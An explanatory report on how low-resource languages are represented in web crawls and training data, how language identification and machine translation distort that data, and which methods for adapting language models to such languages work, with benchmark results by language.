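Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated summary of a 2026 crawl by Common Crawl, puts 122 languages below 0.1% of pages. Gujarati is at 0.0127%, Amharic at 0.0046% (about one page in 22,000), and Kashmiri at 0.0000%. The 1.7 billion in the title is much less reliable than these shares, because the software found speaker numbers for only 7 of the 122 languages.

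A language may have pages in Common Crawl even if its listed share is zero. Common Crawl labels each page with a program called CLD2, which recognises 160 languages, and the table counts only the main language of each page. Thousands of languages therefore can't appear in the table, and CLD2 may fail to recognise Kashmiri.

The crawl also favours English, as Common Crawl (2024) acknowledged when it asked speakers of other languages to send addresses of websites it had missed. *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus* (2024) suggests that this is partly because the crawler runs from the United States, so websites in several languages may send it the English version.

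OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, disputes the claim that half the web is in English. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.6% of websites in February 2026. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026) puts English at 22% of pages on the million most visited sites, and its *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM* puts English at 20% of pages on the whole web.

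Multilingual websites probably explain much of the gap. OBDILCI counts an average of three language versions per site among the most visited sites. If half of all sites are mainly in English and each site has three versions, the English versions of those mainly English sites make up about 17% of all versions. English versions of other sites would raise that share somewhat. Even by this count, few pages on the most visited sites are in the large languages of South Asia: 0.75% are in Hindi, 0.33% in Bengali and 0.20% in Urdu.

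Developers seem to make the imbalance worse when they choose what to train on. Few publish the mix of languages in their training data, so *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimated it by having open models generate random text and sorting the output by language. English made up a much larger share of the output than of Common Crawl. This evidence is indirect, because a model may generate English more often than it appears in the training data.

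### From web pages to training text

A raw crawl is full of menus, advertisements, copies and gibberish. Penedo and colleagues turned 96 Common Crawl snapshots into FineWeb2 in five steps:

1. **Extraction.** They blocked adult websites and kept the main text of each remaining page.
2. **Language identification.** A program called GlotLID gave each document a language label and a confidence score. They dropped documents with low scores, using a different threshold for each language. In Swahili, the threshold that produced the best model removed almost 65% of the documents.
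3. **Removal of duplicates.** A program compared runs of five words to find near-identical documents and kept one from each group.
4. **Filtering.** Rules removed documents that repeated themselves too much, had unusual word lengths or contained fewer than two of the language's most common words.
5. **Word lists.** In low-resource languages with many suspect documents, they kept only those that contained a word typical of that language and rare in others, or whose web address pointed to the language.

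Removing duplicates can change a small language's collection considerably. The previous version of HPLT removed duplicates only within each crawl, so the same pages entered repeatedly from different crawls. In that version, more than 20 languages had at least a quarter of their documents from Wikipedia. After Oepen and colleagues removed duplicates across crawls, the number of such languages fell to seven.

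Penedo and colleagues checked steps 2 to 4 in nine languages by training small models on text from before and after each step. The smallest of these languages were Swahili and Telugu, and the rules for over a thousand smaller languages are extrapolated from the nine.

### How small errors swamp a rare language

Language identification is the step most likely to go wrong for a rare language. Suppose a crawl has a billion pages, of which 1,000 are in language X. If the identification program recognises all 1,000 but also mislabels 0.1% of the other pages as X, it adds about a million wrong pages, and only about one in a thousand pages labelled X is really in X.

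The general formula, for a program that misses none of the real pages, is:

share of correct pages = p / (p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of the crawl that is in X, and f is the share of other pages that the program mislabels as X. For half the pages labeled X to be in X, f has to be about one in a million.

Existing programs are far from that. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) reports an average false-positive rate of 0.006% for GlotLID across 1,351 languages. In the example, that rate would add 60,000 wrong pages to the 1,000 real ones, so less than 2% of the pages would be correct. GlotLID's F1 score on the same test was fairly high, at 87.8 out of 100, but rare languages made up a far larger share of the test's text than they do of the web's.

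The errors fall unevenly across languages. A language with its own script is hard to confuse with another, but one that closely resembles a much larger language can receive most of the mislabeled text. Penedo and colleagues found that such text sometimes made up more than 90% of a small language's data. Before the final step, in roughly a third of about 1,900 languages, more than 10% of documents contained no word typical of the language. Filtering by word lists then raised the share of correct documents by almost 30% in some of the three languages they checked by hand.

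### Measured error rates

According to Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, Kreutzer and colleagues found in 2022 that the automatic labels in many large collections were inaccurate, which harmed the models trained on them.

*CommonLID* is a newer test of the programs themselves. More than 80 volunteers, mostly language-technology researchers, marked lines of web text in languages they spoke, which produced 373,230 lines in 109 languages. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues ran eight programs on these lines and on cleaner texts. The table gives F1 scores for three of the programs, averaged over only the languages each program covers.

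| Test text | CLD2 | OpenLID-v2 | GlotLID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional translations | 87.8 | 90.4 | 96.5 |
| Bibles | 73.8 | 44.6 | 93.0 |
| Web pages | 79.3 | 68.0 | 68.6 |

GlotLID scored far lower on web pages than on Bibles. Bibles supply most of its training text for rare languages, so its high score on them comes partly from being tested on familiar material. CLD2 scored best on web pages, but it covers only 68 of the languages in that test, while GlotLID covers 96.

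The web results may still be too optimistic. The researchers used existing programs to find pages for the volunteers to check, because a random sample would have contained almost nothing in most of the languages. The volunteers never saw pages that those programs failed to recognise, and some had few documents to mark.

A large language model can't easily replace GlotLID. In a smaller combined test, GPT-5, now an older model, scored 66.6 on African languages, compared with 90.6 for GlotLID, and needed far more computing.

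Oepen and colleagues had fluent speakers of 23 languages read between 50 and 1,000 random documents each from the finished HPLT 3.0 collection. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals.

| Language | In the wrong language | Unnatural text |
|---|---|---|
| Bosnian | 66–75% | 3–8% |
| Asturian | 19–31% | 2–8% |
| Croatian | 6–12% | 7–14% |
| Yoruba | 4–11% | 0–5% |
| Hindi | 0–4% | 1–6% |
| Czech | 0–1% | 24–30% |
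| English | 0–1% | 0–5% |

Most of the "Bosnian" text was Serbian. People write Serbian in both the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets, but the identification program had no label for Serbian in the Latin alphabet, so it labeled most of that text Bosnian and some of it Croatian. Much of the "Asturian" text was Spanish. Most of the other languages had few such errors, but the sample included few very small languages.

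FineWeb2's statistics list 506 million words of Middle High German, more than twice as many as for Amharic. Middle High German died out some five centuries ago, and the surviving manuscripts can't plausibly account for so much web text, so most of it is probably mislabeled.

The best result comes from *GlotCC* (2024), a collection for minority languages that also uses GlotLID. It reports an audit of 653 of its languages in which an average of 93% of the text was in the right language, with a median of 100%. The collection excludes documents in which GlotLID detected several languages. Strict filtering can evidently keep a small collection clean, although the Swahili example from FineWeb2 shows how much text a strict threshold can remove.

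### Machine-translated text

Text can be in the right language and still be of poor quality. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) grouped 6.4 billion sentences from the web, in 90 languages, into sets of translations. Translated sentences in the ten languages with the most text appeared in an average of 4.0 languages, compared with 8.6 for the ten languages with the least.

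Sentences that appeared in many languages also tended to be worse translations. On an automatic measure of quality, sentences in only two languages averaged 74.5, and those in eight or more averaged 68.3. The sentences in many languages were also shorter, simpler and more likely to be about conversation and opinion (40.1% against 22.5%). The researchers searched online for a sample of these and found that most came from low-quality articles on subjects such as deciding to be happy. They suspect that publishers write such articles in English to earn advertising money, then run them through translation software.

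Thompson and colleagues inferred that machine translation accounts for a large part of all web text in lower-resource languages. They measured how many languages each sentence appeared in, but they measured quality only for translations among English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. For the 36 languages with the least text, they couldn't calculate what share of all sentences had a translation.

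"A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated" reports that 57.1% of translated sentences appeared in three or more languages. That percentage covers only translated sentences, so it doesn't mean that machines translated 57% of the web. In English, only 9.4% of sentences had any translation.

Human translations of the Bible, which appears in more languages than almost any other text, could explain some of this pattern but not most of it, because religion made up only 5.4% of a sample of English sentences with translations in seven or more other languages. The makers of another collection of translations also told Thompson and colleagues that simple rules for detecting translation plug-ins removed most of the collection's text in low-resource languages.

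The fluent speakers who checked HPLT 3.0 found much less of a problem. They marked at most 5% of Yoruba documents and 6% of Hindi ones as unnatural, a category that included very obvious machine translation, keyword lists and boilerplate. But they saw only text that had passed the filters, and they could easily have missed fluent translations. The category is also subjective. One Czech reader marked 34% of documents as unnatural and another marked 1%.

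Thompson and colleagues used crawls that ended in February 2020, before chatbots. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) has newer figures on pages that AI wrote or edited. The share of such pages was 2.2 percentage points lower among bilingual pages than among English-only ones in February 2023, and 12.7 points lower in August 2026. The detection software's accuracy varied by language, so the estimate for non-English pages doesn't describe any particular language, and the gap doesn't establish that AI text is mainly an English problem.

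Oepen and colleagues deliberately machine-translated high-quality English documents to get more text in under-represented languages. Unlike machine translations collected from the web by accident, these have a known source, so a developer can leave them out.

### Small Wikipedias

Wikipedia is usually one of the cleaner sources, but a small edition may have few editors who know the language well enough to correct a bad article. This could create a loop in which someone with little knowledge of the language publishes machine-translated articles, a developer trains a model on them, and the model's errors end up in the next batch of articles.

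Parts of this loop are well documented. Small collections do rely on Wikipedia, although Penedo and colleagues found that it supplied only a small fraction of the text in most languages. They also found so much English in some Wikipedias that English words appeared on the lists of common words they were compiling for other languages.

A bad Wikipedia can also worsen the selection of text from the rest of the web. Penedo and colleagues used each language's Wikipedia as a standard for normal text when setting many of their filters. If the Wikipedia articles are poor translations, the filters may keep similar text from other sites and discard good text that looks different.

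None of these audits traced specific errors all the way from a Wikipedia article into a model and back into new articles. The risk of such a loop is probably greatest in the few languages where Wikipedia still supplies a large part of the collection.

### Religious texts and dictionaries

For most languages, Bible websites supply more of the available text than Wikipedia does. In 70% of FineWeb2's 1,868 language-script combinations, more than half of the documents came from Bible or Wikipedia websites, mostly from Bible websites. Oepen and colleagues found up to 25 languages in HPLT 3.0, many of them African, in which biblical websites supplied more than half of the documents.

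Bible translations are long and carefully edited, and they exist in languages with almost nothing else online. But they limit a model to the same narrow vocabulary as the New Testament vectors of Dufter and colleagues, and their style is formal or old-fashioned.

Religious texts also affect which other texts developers find. Language identification programs such as GlotLID learn to recognize many rare languages only from religious text, and Ortiz Suarez and colleagues note that GlotLID tends to pick out religious pages when sorting the web. A forum post in the same language, with slang and uneven spelling, is more likely to be mislabeled. The Bible may therefore dominate these collections partly because of the sorting and partly because there is little other text.

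Researchers can also lose access to datasets. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues list JW300 among those that researchers once used widely but are no longer allowed to use. Whether communities agreed to such uses is a separate question.

Dictionaries cover everyday vocabulary that the Bible lacks, and their word lists can help identify a language, as in the last step of FineWeb2. But an entry such as "net: a device for catching fish" shows little about how people use the word in a sentence.

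### Languages that people mainly speak

People who speak a language every day may write in another one. Nigerian Pidgin has 85 million speakers but isn't among the 80 largest languages in FineWeb2. Filters can easily discard the text that does exist because it is so similar to English. When Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used a program to remove stray English lines from their collection, they had to exempt Nigerian Pidgin because the program misclassified too much of it as English. Penedo and colleagues had a similar problem with English-based pidgins, since few of their words are rare in other languages.

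FineWeb2 has 844 million words of Moroccan Arabic, more than it has of Basque, but the figure depends on how one separates the varieties of Arabic. Even the volunteers for *CommonLID* often disagreed about which variety a line was in. Of the 2,043 lines that received two different labels, 1,218 were labelled as two kinds of Arabic.

Radio programmes and other recordings could supply language that nobody has written down. A text model can't use them until a person or a speech recogniser transcribes them, and the recogniser must itself be trained on transcribed recordings of the language. Recordings also have biases. Newsreaders use a more formal and standard variety than most listeners do, and a Bible reading has the same narrow range of language as the written text. Recorded conversation is closer to everyday speech but harder to transcribe, because people interrupt each other, switch languages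 and use words with no agreed spelling.

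## Experiments in teaching an existing model a new language

Longpre and colleagues found that training a model from scratch is worthwhile only above a certain amount of text, which few languages have. People building for speakers of a low-resource language therefore almost always start from an existing model. They can train it further, attach new parts to it, explain the language in the prompt, or put a translator between the user and the model.

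### Continued pretraining

In continued pretraining, a finished model goes back to predicting the next token, this time on text in the new language. Zamir and colleagues used this method in *BYOL* for languages with between 5 million and 2 billion words of web text. They reasoned that languages with more text need only light adaptation, and they sent languages with less through a translation system. For Chichewa and Māori they proceeded as follows:

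1. **Cleaning.** GPT-5 treated each web page as a rough draft, corrected it, expanded on what was there and removed toxic material.
2. **Enlarging.** Microsoft's Azure Translator turned educational web pages from English into the target language.
3. **Mixing.** They combined equal amounts of cleaned text, translated text and English, which came to 433 million tokens for Chichewa and 745 million for Māori.
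4. **Training.** Gemma 3 models of three sizes went through the mixture four times.

Only about 144 million tokens of the Chichewa mixture came from Chichewa web pages. Under the assumptions used earlier for Hindi, training the 4-billion-parameter model takes about 29 hours on one AI chip and costs about $90, excluding cleaning and translation.

The table gives average scores on 12 tests, as percentages.

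| Parameters | Chichewa before | Chichewa after | Māori before | Māori after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 32.0 | 39.2 | 30.3 | 37.7 |
| 4 billion | 40.0 | 51.8 | 36.1 | 47.7 |
| 12 billion | 50.7 | 57.3 | 44.9 | 51.8 |

In both languages, the adapted 4-billion-parameter model beat the original 12-billion one, and English scores hardly changed. The models improved most at writing the language. On chrF++, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation, the 4-billion model's score for translating into Chichewa rose from 23 to 49. But the 12-billion model's score on school mathematics in Māori fell from 58 to 52.

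Training on raw Chichewa web text alone raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 40.0 to 48.8, about three quarters of the total gain. Cleaning that text added 0.7 points, English text added 0.2, and the translated pages added 2.2.

The averages probably overstate the method's benefit, because Azure Translator also produced nine of the 12 tests. A model trained on Azure's Chichewa may score well partly because those tests use similar Chichewa. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 4.5 and 7.2 points on the two multiple-choice tests that professional translators prepared, and 14 and 18 points on two of the machine-translated ones. The tests cover different skills, so these results don't prove that machine translation caused the larger gains.

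### Forgetting and how to prevent it

Because languages share a model's parameters, training on a new one can make the model lose its ability in earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *MEUSLI* (2026) describes an extreme case in a speech recogniser built on a language model. After further training on Ukrainian alone, its word error rate in Spanish rose from 4% to 90%, and it produced Ukrainian when people spoke other languages. When the researchers mixed in 1,000 samples per language from the earlier training data, the Spanish error rate was 4.8% and the model still learned Ukrainian.

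*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls this kind of mixing the most widely used defence against forgetting. In *EstLLM*, Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) tested it on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They trained one version only on Estonian and another on a mixture of about one quarter Estonian and three quarters English, code, mathematics and instructions. The translation scores below are BLEU, another measure of overlap with a reference.

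| Version | Estonian tests | English tests | English to Estonian | Estonian to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.0 | 76.9 | 13.5 | 33.7 |
| Estonian only | 64.1 | 67.0 | 34.3 | 18.1 |
| Mixture | 69.5 | 75.4 | 28.1 | 36.8 |

The mixture prevented most of the loss in English and also produced better results in Estonian. On an Estonian reading test, training on Estonian alone left the score at 67.0, while the mixture raised it to 77.2. Answering questions about a text takes reasoning as well as vocabulary, and the Estonian-only model had probably lost some reasoning ability while gaining vocabulary. The mixed run was also longer, so the extra training may account for part of the difference.

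The choice of training text also affects the results. In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) adapted several open models to 20 African languages, using text in those languages and some in English, French, Portuguese and Arabic. Training on this ordinary text alone greatly improved the 12-billion-parameter model's translations but slightly lowered its scores in mathematics (from 24.1 to 23.8) and general knowledge (from 48.2 to 46.7). Adding about 2 billion tokens of code and mathematics and a little translated text raised the scores to 30.9 and 48.5.

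Another remedy is arithmetic on the finished models. Zamir and colleagues combined three versions of Gemma 3, parameter by parameter:

M = G + α(C − G) + β(E − G)

G is the original pretrained model, C is Google's chat version of it, and E is the version trained on Chichewa. The first bracket is what the model gained from Google's chat training, and the second is what it gained from training on Chichewa. The best balance between Chichewa and English came with α at 0.4 and β at 0.6. Without merging, the 4-billion-parameter Chichewa model had become worse in many other languages and lost much of its safety training. It scored 42 on an English test of toxic language, against 81 for Google's version. Merging raised its score to 78 without further training. Dorkin and colleagues used a similar method, which raised their chat model's average Estonian score from 57.6 to 63.9.

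The model that scores highest in a language before further training isn't necessarily the best one to start from. Apertus, the Swiss model trained on over 1,000 languages, initially scored well above Llama in Estonian (63.6 to 54.0) but slightly below it after the same kind of training (68.0 to 69.5). Yu and colleagues likewise found that a model's multilingual scores poorly predicted how well it would adapt.

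Continued pretraining fails when there is too little text to learn from, and it may always work less well than including the language in the original pretraining. *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, which studied specialised subjects rather than languages, found that including the specialised text in the original pretraining worked better than adding it later, even when some of the original text was mixed in with it. If the same is true of languages, then when the companies that train the original models leave out a small language, nobody else can fully make up for it afterwards.

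### Small added modules

A cheaper method is to freeze the model and train only a small module attached to it. The best-known kind, LoRA, leaves each large table of parameters W as it is and learns a correction:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million parameters. B might have 4,096 rows and 64 columns, and A 64 rows and 4,096 columns. Training then adjusts about 524,000 parameters, or 3% as many as W contains. The 64 is the module's rank, and a higher rank lets the module learn more. Removing the module restores the old model exactly, so a developer can keep one model and a separate module for each language.

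Training such modules requires as much text as training the whole model. Zamir and colleagues trained them for Chichewa on the 4-billion-parameter model, which scored 40.0 beforehand. A module of rank 64 raised the score to 43.6 and one of rank 512 raised it to 49.6, while training every parameter raised it to 51.8. The smaller module therefore achieved less than a third of the gain from full training. Learning a language evidently requires more changes than a small module can represent, and a module large enough to represent most of them loses much of the advantage of training fewer parameters.

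### New vocabulary

Modules don't help if the tokenizer can't handle the script. Santali, a language of India, has its own alphabet. *It's All About In-Context Learning! Teaching Extremely Low-Resource Languages to LLMs* (Li, Zhao and Scarton, 2025) reports that the tokenizer of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model cut nearly all Santali text into single bytes. Each letter takes up three bytes, so the model needs about three tokens to read one letter.

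The remedy for a missing script is to add tokens for it and continue pretraining until the model has learned what they mean. Li, Zhao and Scarton cite an experiment with XLM-R, an encoder for 100 languages, and N'Ko, a West African script. A larger vocabulary and more pretraining together raised the model's accuracy at sorting texts by topic by 17 percentage points. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. The new tokens are also useless without enough text to train them on.

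### Teaching a language in the prompt

A model can also pick up some of a language from the prompt, with no change to its parameters. Li, Zhao and Scarton compared this with training in 20 low-resource languages, five of them in rare scripts. Three small models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, had to assign sentences to one of seven topics. Always choosing the commonest topic would give an accuracy of 25%. The researchers tried three kinds of help:

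- **Word-level help:** the prompt gives an English translation of every word in the sentence.
- **Sentence-level help:** the prompt includes a similar sentence in the language with its English translation, but not its topic.
- **Fine-tuning:** the model trains on sentences labelled with their topics, through a module even smaller than LoRA.

In languages where a model had scored below 30% without an example, giving it one translated sentence raised accuracy by more than 22 points on average. The largest gain was 36 points, in Santali. In languages where it had scored above 30%, the average gain was under 7 points. The example had to resemble the sentence being tested, and a random one often lowered accuracy.

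Word-level help always improved two of the models, but the third, Llama 3.2, often did worse when the dictionary was poor. The researchers made most of the dictionaries with translation software. For three languages that the software couldn't handle, they extracted word pairs from the translated test collection, and accuracy rose by around 60 points. They left that result out of their main comparison because the pairs could reveal the correct English translation.

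Fine-tuning worked best in languages the models could already partly handle, beating the best prompt by 8 to 13 points on average. It failed in the least familiar scripts. In Santali, the DeepSeek model remained slightly below 25% even after training, because it had memorised its examples without learning anything that applied to new sentences. A community with a rare script and a small budget would therefore do better to pay for a few hundred translations than for labels.

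Sorting by topic is an easy test, however, because a single word such as "goalkeeper" can be enough to identify the topic. When the researchers tried reading comprehension in 11 of the languages, translated passages still helped in most cases, but less than in topic sorting, and word-level help didn't work.

### Grammar books in the prompt

Newer models can process a whole book in one prompt, and many languages with almost no web text have a grammar written by a linguist. In one experiment, a model that had not been trained on Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, began to translate it when given a 500-page grammar. This suggested that a model could learn a language from explanations, as adult learners do.

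In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the book's example sentences and word pairs from its explanations and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored its translations with chrF++.

| In the prompt | Length in words | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
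| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A few examples chosen to match each sentence | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the examples. The whole book scored slightly higher than the examples alone in one translation direction, but Aycock and colleagues showed that the number of test words that appeared in the prompt could account for the difference. Choosing a few relevant examples did better still in that direction, with less than a hundredth of the text. Gemini already had some ability in Guarani, and its translations into the language scored lower with the whole book than with no book (22.2 against 26.6).

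They also trained a small translation model on the book's 1,239 example sentences, in an hour on one graphics chip. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, about the same as Gemini with the whole book, but only 28.6 when translating into English.

*Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) also found that grammar passages helped little with Manchu compared with a dictionary and example sentences. In *Back to School*, Hus and Anastasopoulos (2024) reported encouraging improvements in 16 languages from dictionaries and grammar books. This is compatible with the other results because grammar books contain many examples.

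The models in these tests had no practice using such material. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to use it. They gave the model prompts containing dictionary entries, examples and grammar passages for 11 languages and varieties, and rewarded it for translations close to the reference translation. In five unrelated languages not included in this training, its average score rose from 18 to 27 out of 100. Ordinary training on correct translations lowered the score to 9, because the model learned the training languages rather than how to use the prompt.

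Training didn't make the grammar much more useful. When Šnajdr and colleagues repeated the training, leaving out one of the three components each time, the score for translating into Kalamang fell by 8.4 points without the dictionary, 7.3 without the examples and 1.5 without the grammar. For translation, at least, a linguist with limited time should collect sentences and words before writing a grammar. A score of 27 is still far too low for anyone to rely on the translations.

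### Pivot translation

All these methods try to teach the model the language. Pivot translation leaves the model unchanged. A program translates the question into English, the model answers in English, and a program translates the answer back. If the translations are good, the model itself doesn't seem to need to cover the language. Speakers of every language could use the best English-language model on the day it came out, without anyone having to retrain it. Dedicated translation systems are also still better than LLMs at translating most low-resource languages.

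Zamir and colleagues tested the idea in Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada. They trained two small models to translate between Inuktitut and English, one for each direction, which beat Azure Translator by about 4 BLEU points on average. Judging by the published dimensions, each model has about 70 million parameters and would take a few hours to train on one AI chip. They then gave GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 a general knowledge test in English, in Inuktitut, and in English translated from Inuktitut.

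The models lost more than half their accuracy when the questions were in Inuktitut. Translating the questions into English raised accuracy by 14.6 percentage points for GPT-4o, 14.4 for GPT-4.1 and 11.5 for GPT-5, but most of the gap remained. Because the test was multiple-choice, it didn't require translating answers back into Inuktitut, which is the harder direction. The new system scored 51.2 on chrF++ when translating into English and 45.7 when translating into Inuktitut.

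Inuktitut is also an unusually favourable case, because its translation models learned from 1.3 million sentence pairs, nearly all from the debates of Nunavut's parliament, which are published in Inuktitut and English. *BYOL* reserves pivot translation for languages with the least text, but few of those languages have a parliament that publishes translated debates. Kalamang, by comparison, has about 3,300 translated sentences. Of the five rare-script languages that Li, Zhao and Scarton studied, three had no reliable translation system.

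Some languages no longer need pivot translation. According to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), Gemini 2.0, now an old model, sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Claude Fable 5.2's knowledge score in Yoruba is so close to its English score that translation could raise it very little. Pivot translation is therefore most useful for languages that have a good translator but that LLMs still handle badly.

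Even a good translator loses information that these tests don't measure. Many languages have different words for an older and a younger brother. English has one word for both, so the distinction disappears when a question is translated into English, and the translator has to guess when translating the answer back. The English-language model's answer may also reflect the customs of English speakers, because nothing in the translated question shows where it came from. A test translated from English can't detect these losses, because everything in it could already be said in English.

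Some requests cannot be handled through translation. If an Estonian pupil asks for help with the grammar of an essay, translating the essay removes the mistakes. Training the model on Estonian helps with such requests. The final chat model of Dorkin and colleagues scored 83.1 on an Estonian grammar test and 57.8 on noun endings, compared with 65.7 and 41.7 for the original Llama chat model.

Pivoting also makes people wait longer, because the system must translate the question and then finish at least a sentence of the answer before translating it. A model that works directly in the user's language can show its answer word by word. Pivoting adds little computation if the translation models are as small as the Inuktitut ones, and it may even save money when the tokenizer handles English much more efficiently than the user's language.

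### Regional models and the best general models

Universities, companies and governments increasingly use continued pretraining to build models for one country or region. They may have political reasons for owning such a model, but speakers will want to know whether it works better than the leading general models.

*EstLLM*'s chat version averaged 63.9 on nine Estonian tests, well ahead of other models of similar size. The next best, a European model called EuroLLM with 9 billion parameters, scored 55.0. *AfriqueLLM*'s 12-billion-parameter model scored 66.2 in translation, slightly more than a dedicated translation system with 54 billion parameters (65.7). But both comparisons included only open models, most of them small. Yu and colleagues note that proprietary models outperform open ones by a wider margin in African languages than in others.

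Zamir and colleagues compared their 12-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o, a large proprietary model, on 1,000 questions about Wikipedia articles in Chichewa. GPT-5, used as the judge, preferred the smaller model's answers 49% of the time. A tie with a far larger system is impressive, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the stronger GPT-5 was already available when *BYOL* came out in January 2026.

The builders' own methods also suggest that the general models were ahead. Zamir and colleagues used GPT-5 to rewrite their Chichewa and Māori text, and Yu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to translate material into 17 African languages because it did well on African-language tests. None of these results shows a regional model beating the best general model of its time. The case for regional models rests more on their size, which lets universities and hospitals run them on their own computers and lets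 anyone adapt them further.

### Text, cost and gain

The gains below come from different tests and starting points, so they don't show which methods work better. The dollar figures are estimates based on the same assumptions as before and cover only the main training run.

| Method and example | Text needed | Cost | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining, Chichewa, 4 billion parameters | 433 million tokens, a third from Chichewa web pages | About $90 | 12 on average |
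| Continued pretraining, Estonian, 8 billion parameters | 48 billion tokens, mostly not Estonian | About $4,800 | 16 on average |
| Continued pretraining, 20 African languages, 12 billion parameters | 25 billion tokens | About $3,800 | 14 in translation, 7 in mathematics |
| Added module, Chichewa, rank 64 to 512 | Same as for full training | Less memory than full training | 4 to 10 on average |
| New vocabulary, N'Ko | Enough running text to train the new tokens | A further pretraining run | 17 in sorting by topic |
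| Translated sentence in the prompt, least-known languages | A small collection of translated sentences | No training, longer prompts | Over 22 in sorting by topic |
| Matching examples in the prompt, Kalamang | 1,239 translated sentences | No training, about 800 extra words per prompt | 21 to 28 in translation |
| Pivot translation, Inuktitut | 1.3 million translated sentences | A few chip-hours, then two translations per exchange | 12 to 15 in general knowledge |

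## Accuracy, safety and price of finished models by language

Most people who speak a low-resource language will use a finished product from a large company. The best of these products have improved a great deal, and on multiple-choice tests they now do almost as well in Swahili or Yoruba as in English. They still write many languages worse than they read them, and they fail almost completely in a few of the smaller languages that researchers have tested. The same paragraph also usually takes more tokens in a low-resource language than in English, which makes the products slower and more expensive to use.

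### Exam questions translated from English

MMLU is an English multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects. Anthropic publishes a table of its Claude models' scores on Global-MMLU, a version of the exam in 42 languages. An older Anthropic table covers professional translations of MMLU. Both tables give each score as a percentage of the same model's English score.

| Language | Claude Haiku 3.5 (2024) | Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Claude Haiku 5.5 (2026) | Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) |
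|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spanish | 94.6% | 98.0% | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| Indonesian | 91.2% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 99.4% |
| Bengali | 72.9% | 95.2% | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Swahili | 64.7% | 89.5% | 94.0% | 99.2% |
| Yoruba | 46.1% | 78.9% | 87.0% | 98.5% |

Opus 4 scored 21.1% lower in Yoruba than in English. Fable 5.2, released about 18 months later, scores 1.5% lower. Haiku 5.5, the smallest current model in the table, does better in Swahili and Yoruba than Opus 4 did. By 2025, models had little left to gain in Indonesian, a medium-resource language.

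Scores from different years are only roughly comparable, because the translations differ and the current models use maximum reasoning effort. Expressing scores as percentages of the English score also makes the old results look better than they were. If Haiku 3.5 answered 80% of the questions correctly in English, a relative score of 46.1% means it answered about 37% correctly, while guessing among four answers gives 25%. Neither problem is large enough to explain the improvement in Yoruba.

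Yoruba has the lowest scores of the 15 languages in Anthropic's table, but thousands of languages have less text than Yoruba. Researchers needed a different test to measure how well models perform in some of those languages.

### Everyday questions written in each language

*Global PIQA* (2025) is a test of common sense that more than 350 researchers in over 65 countries wrote by hand, and its results now include models from 2026. It has two halves:

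- **The native half** has 100 questions in each of 136 language varieties. Speakers wrote nearly all of them directly in the language, and about 60% refer to local food, customs or other things specific to a culture. Each question has two possible answers.
- **The translated half** has 103 questions that two English speakers wrote to be as free of local culture as possible. Google's Gemini models translated them into 131 varieties, and native speakers corrected the results. Each question has four possible answers.

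At least one model reached 90% in all but 6 of the 131 varieties on the translated half, and in all but 12 of the 136 on the native half. Human volunteers in 12 varieties averaged 95% on the native questions, so the best models are close to human level at this task in most of the languages tested.

Some languages are exceptions, with much lower accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, answered every translated question correctly in English but only 32% of them in Ekpeye, a language of southern Nigeria. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 20% in Ekpeye, slightly worse than guessing.

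Because guessing gives 50% on one half and 25% on the other, the raw scores can't be compared directly. A standard correction is:

adjusted score = (accuracy − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate)

An adjusted score of 0% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect. The table shows the highest adjusted score any model achieved in each language.

| Language | Country | Translated half | Native half | Translated, adjusted | Native, adjusted |
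|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ekpeye | Nigeria | 33% | 65% | 11% | 30% |
| Idoma | Nigeria | 37% | 75% | 16% | 50% |
| Isoko | Nigeria | 60% | 96% | 47% | 92% |
| Urhobo | Nigeria | 66% | 89% | 55% | 78% |
| Lingala | DR Congo | 92% | 72% | 89% | 44% |
| Plateau Malagasy | Madagascar | 95% | 76% | 93% | 52% |

Each language has only about 100 questions, so a raw score of 72% could easily be nine points too high or too low. The differences in Lingala and Malagasy are larger than that. Having many speakers doesn't guarantee high accuracy either. Sundanese, which has tens of millions of speakers in Indonesia, appears only in the native half, where the best model scored 70%.

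### Why the two kinds of test disagree

*Global PIQA* interprets the results for Lingala and Malagasy as a sign that the models understand these languages but know less about the lives of the people who speak them. A test translated from English can't detect this weakness. MMLU, for example, includes questions about American law and history, so a model can get a perfect score on a Yoruba translation without knowing anything about Nigeria.

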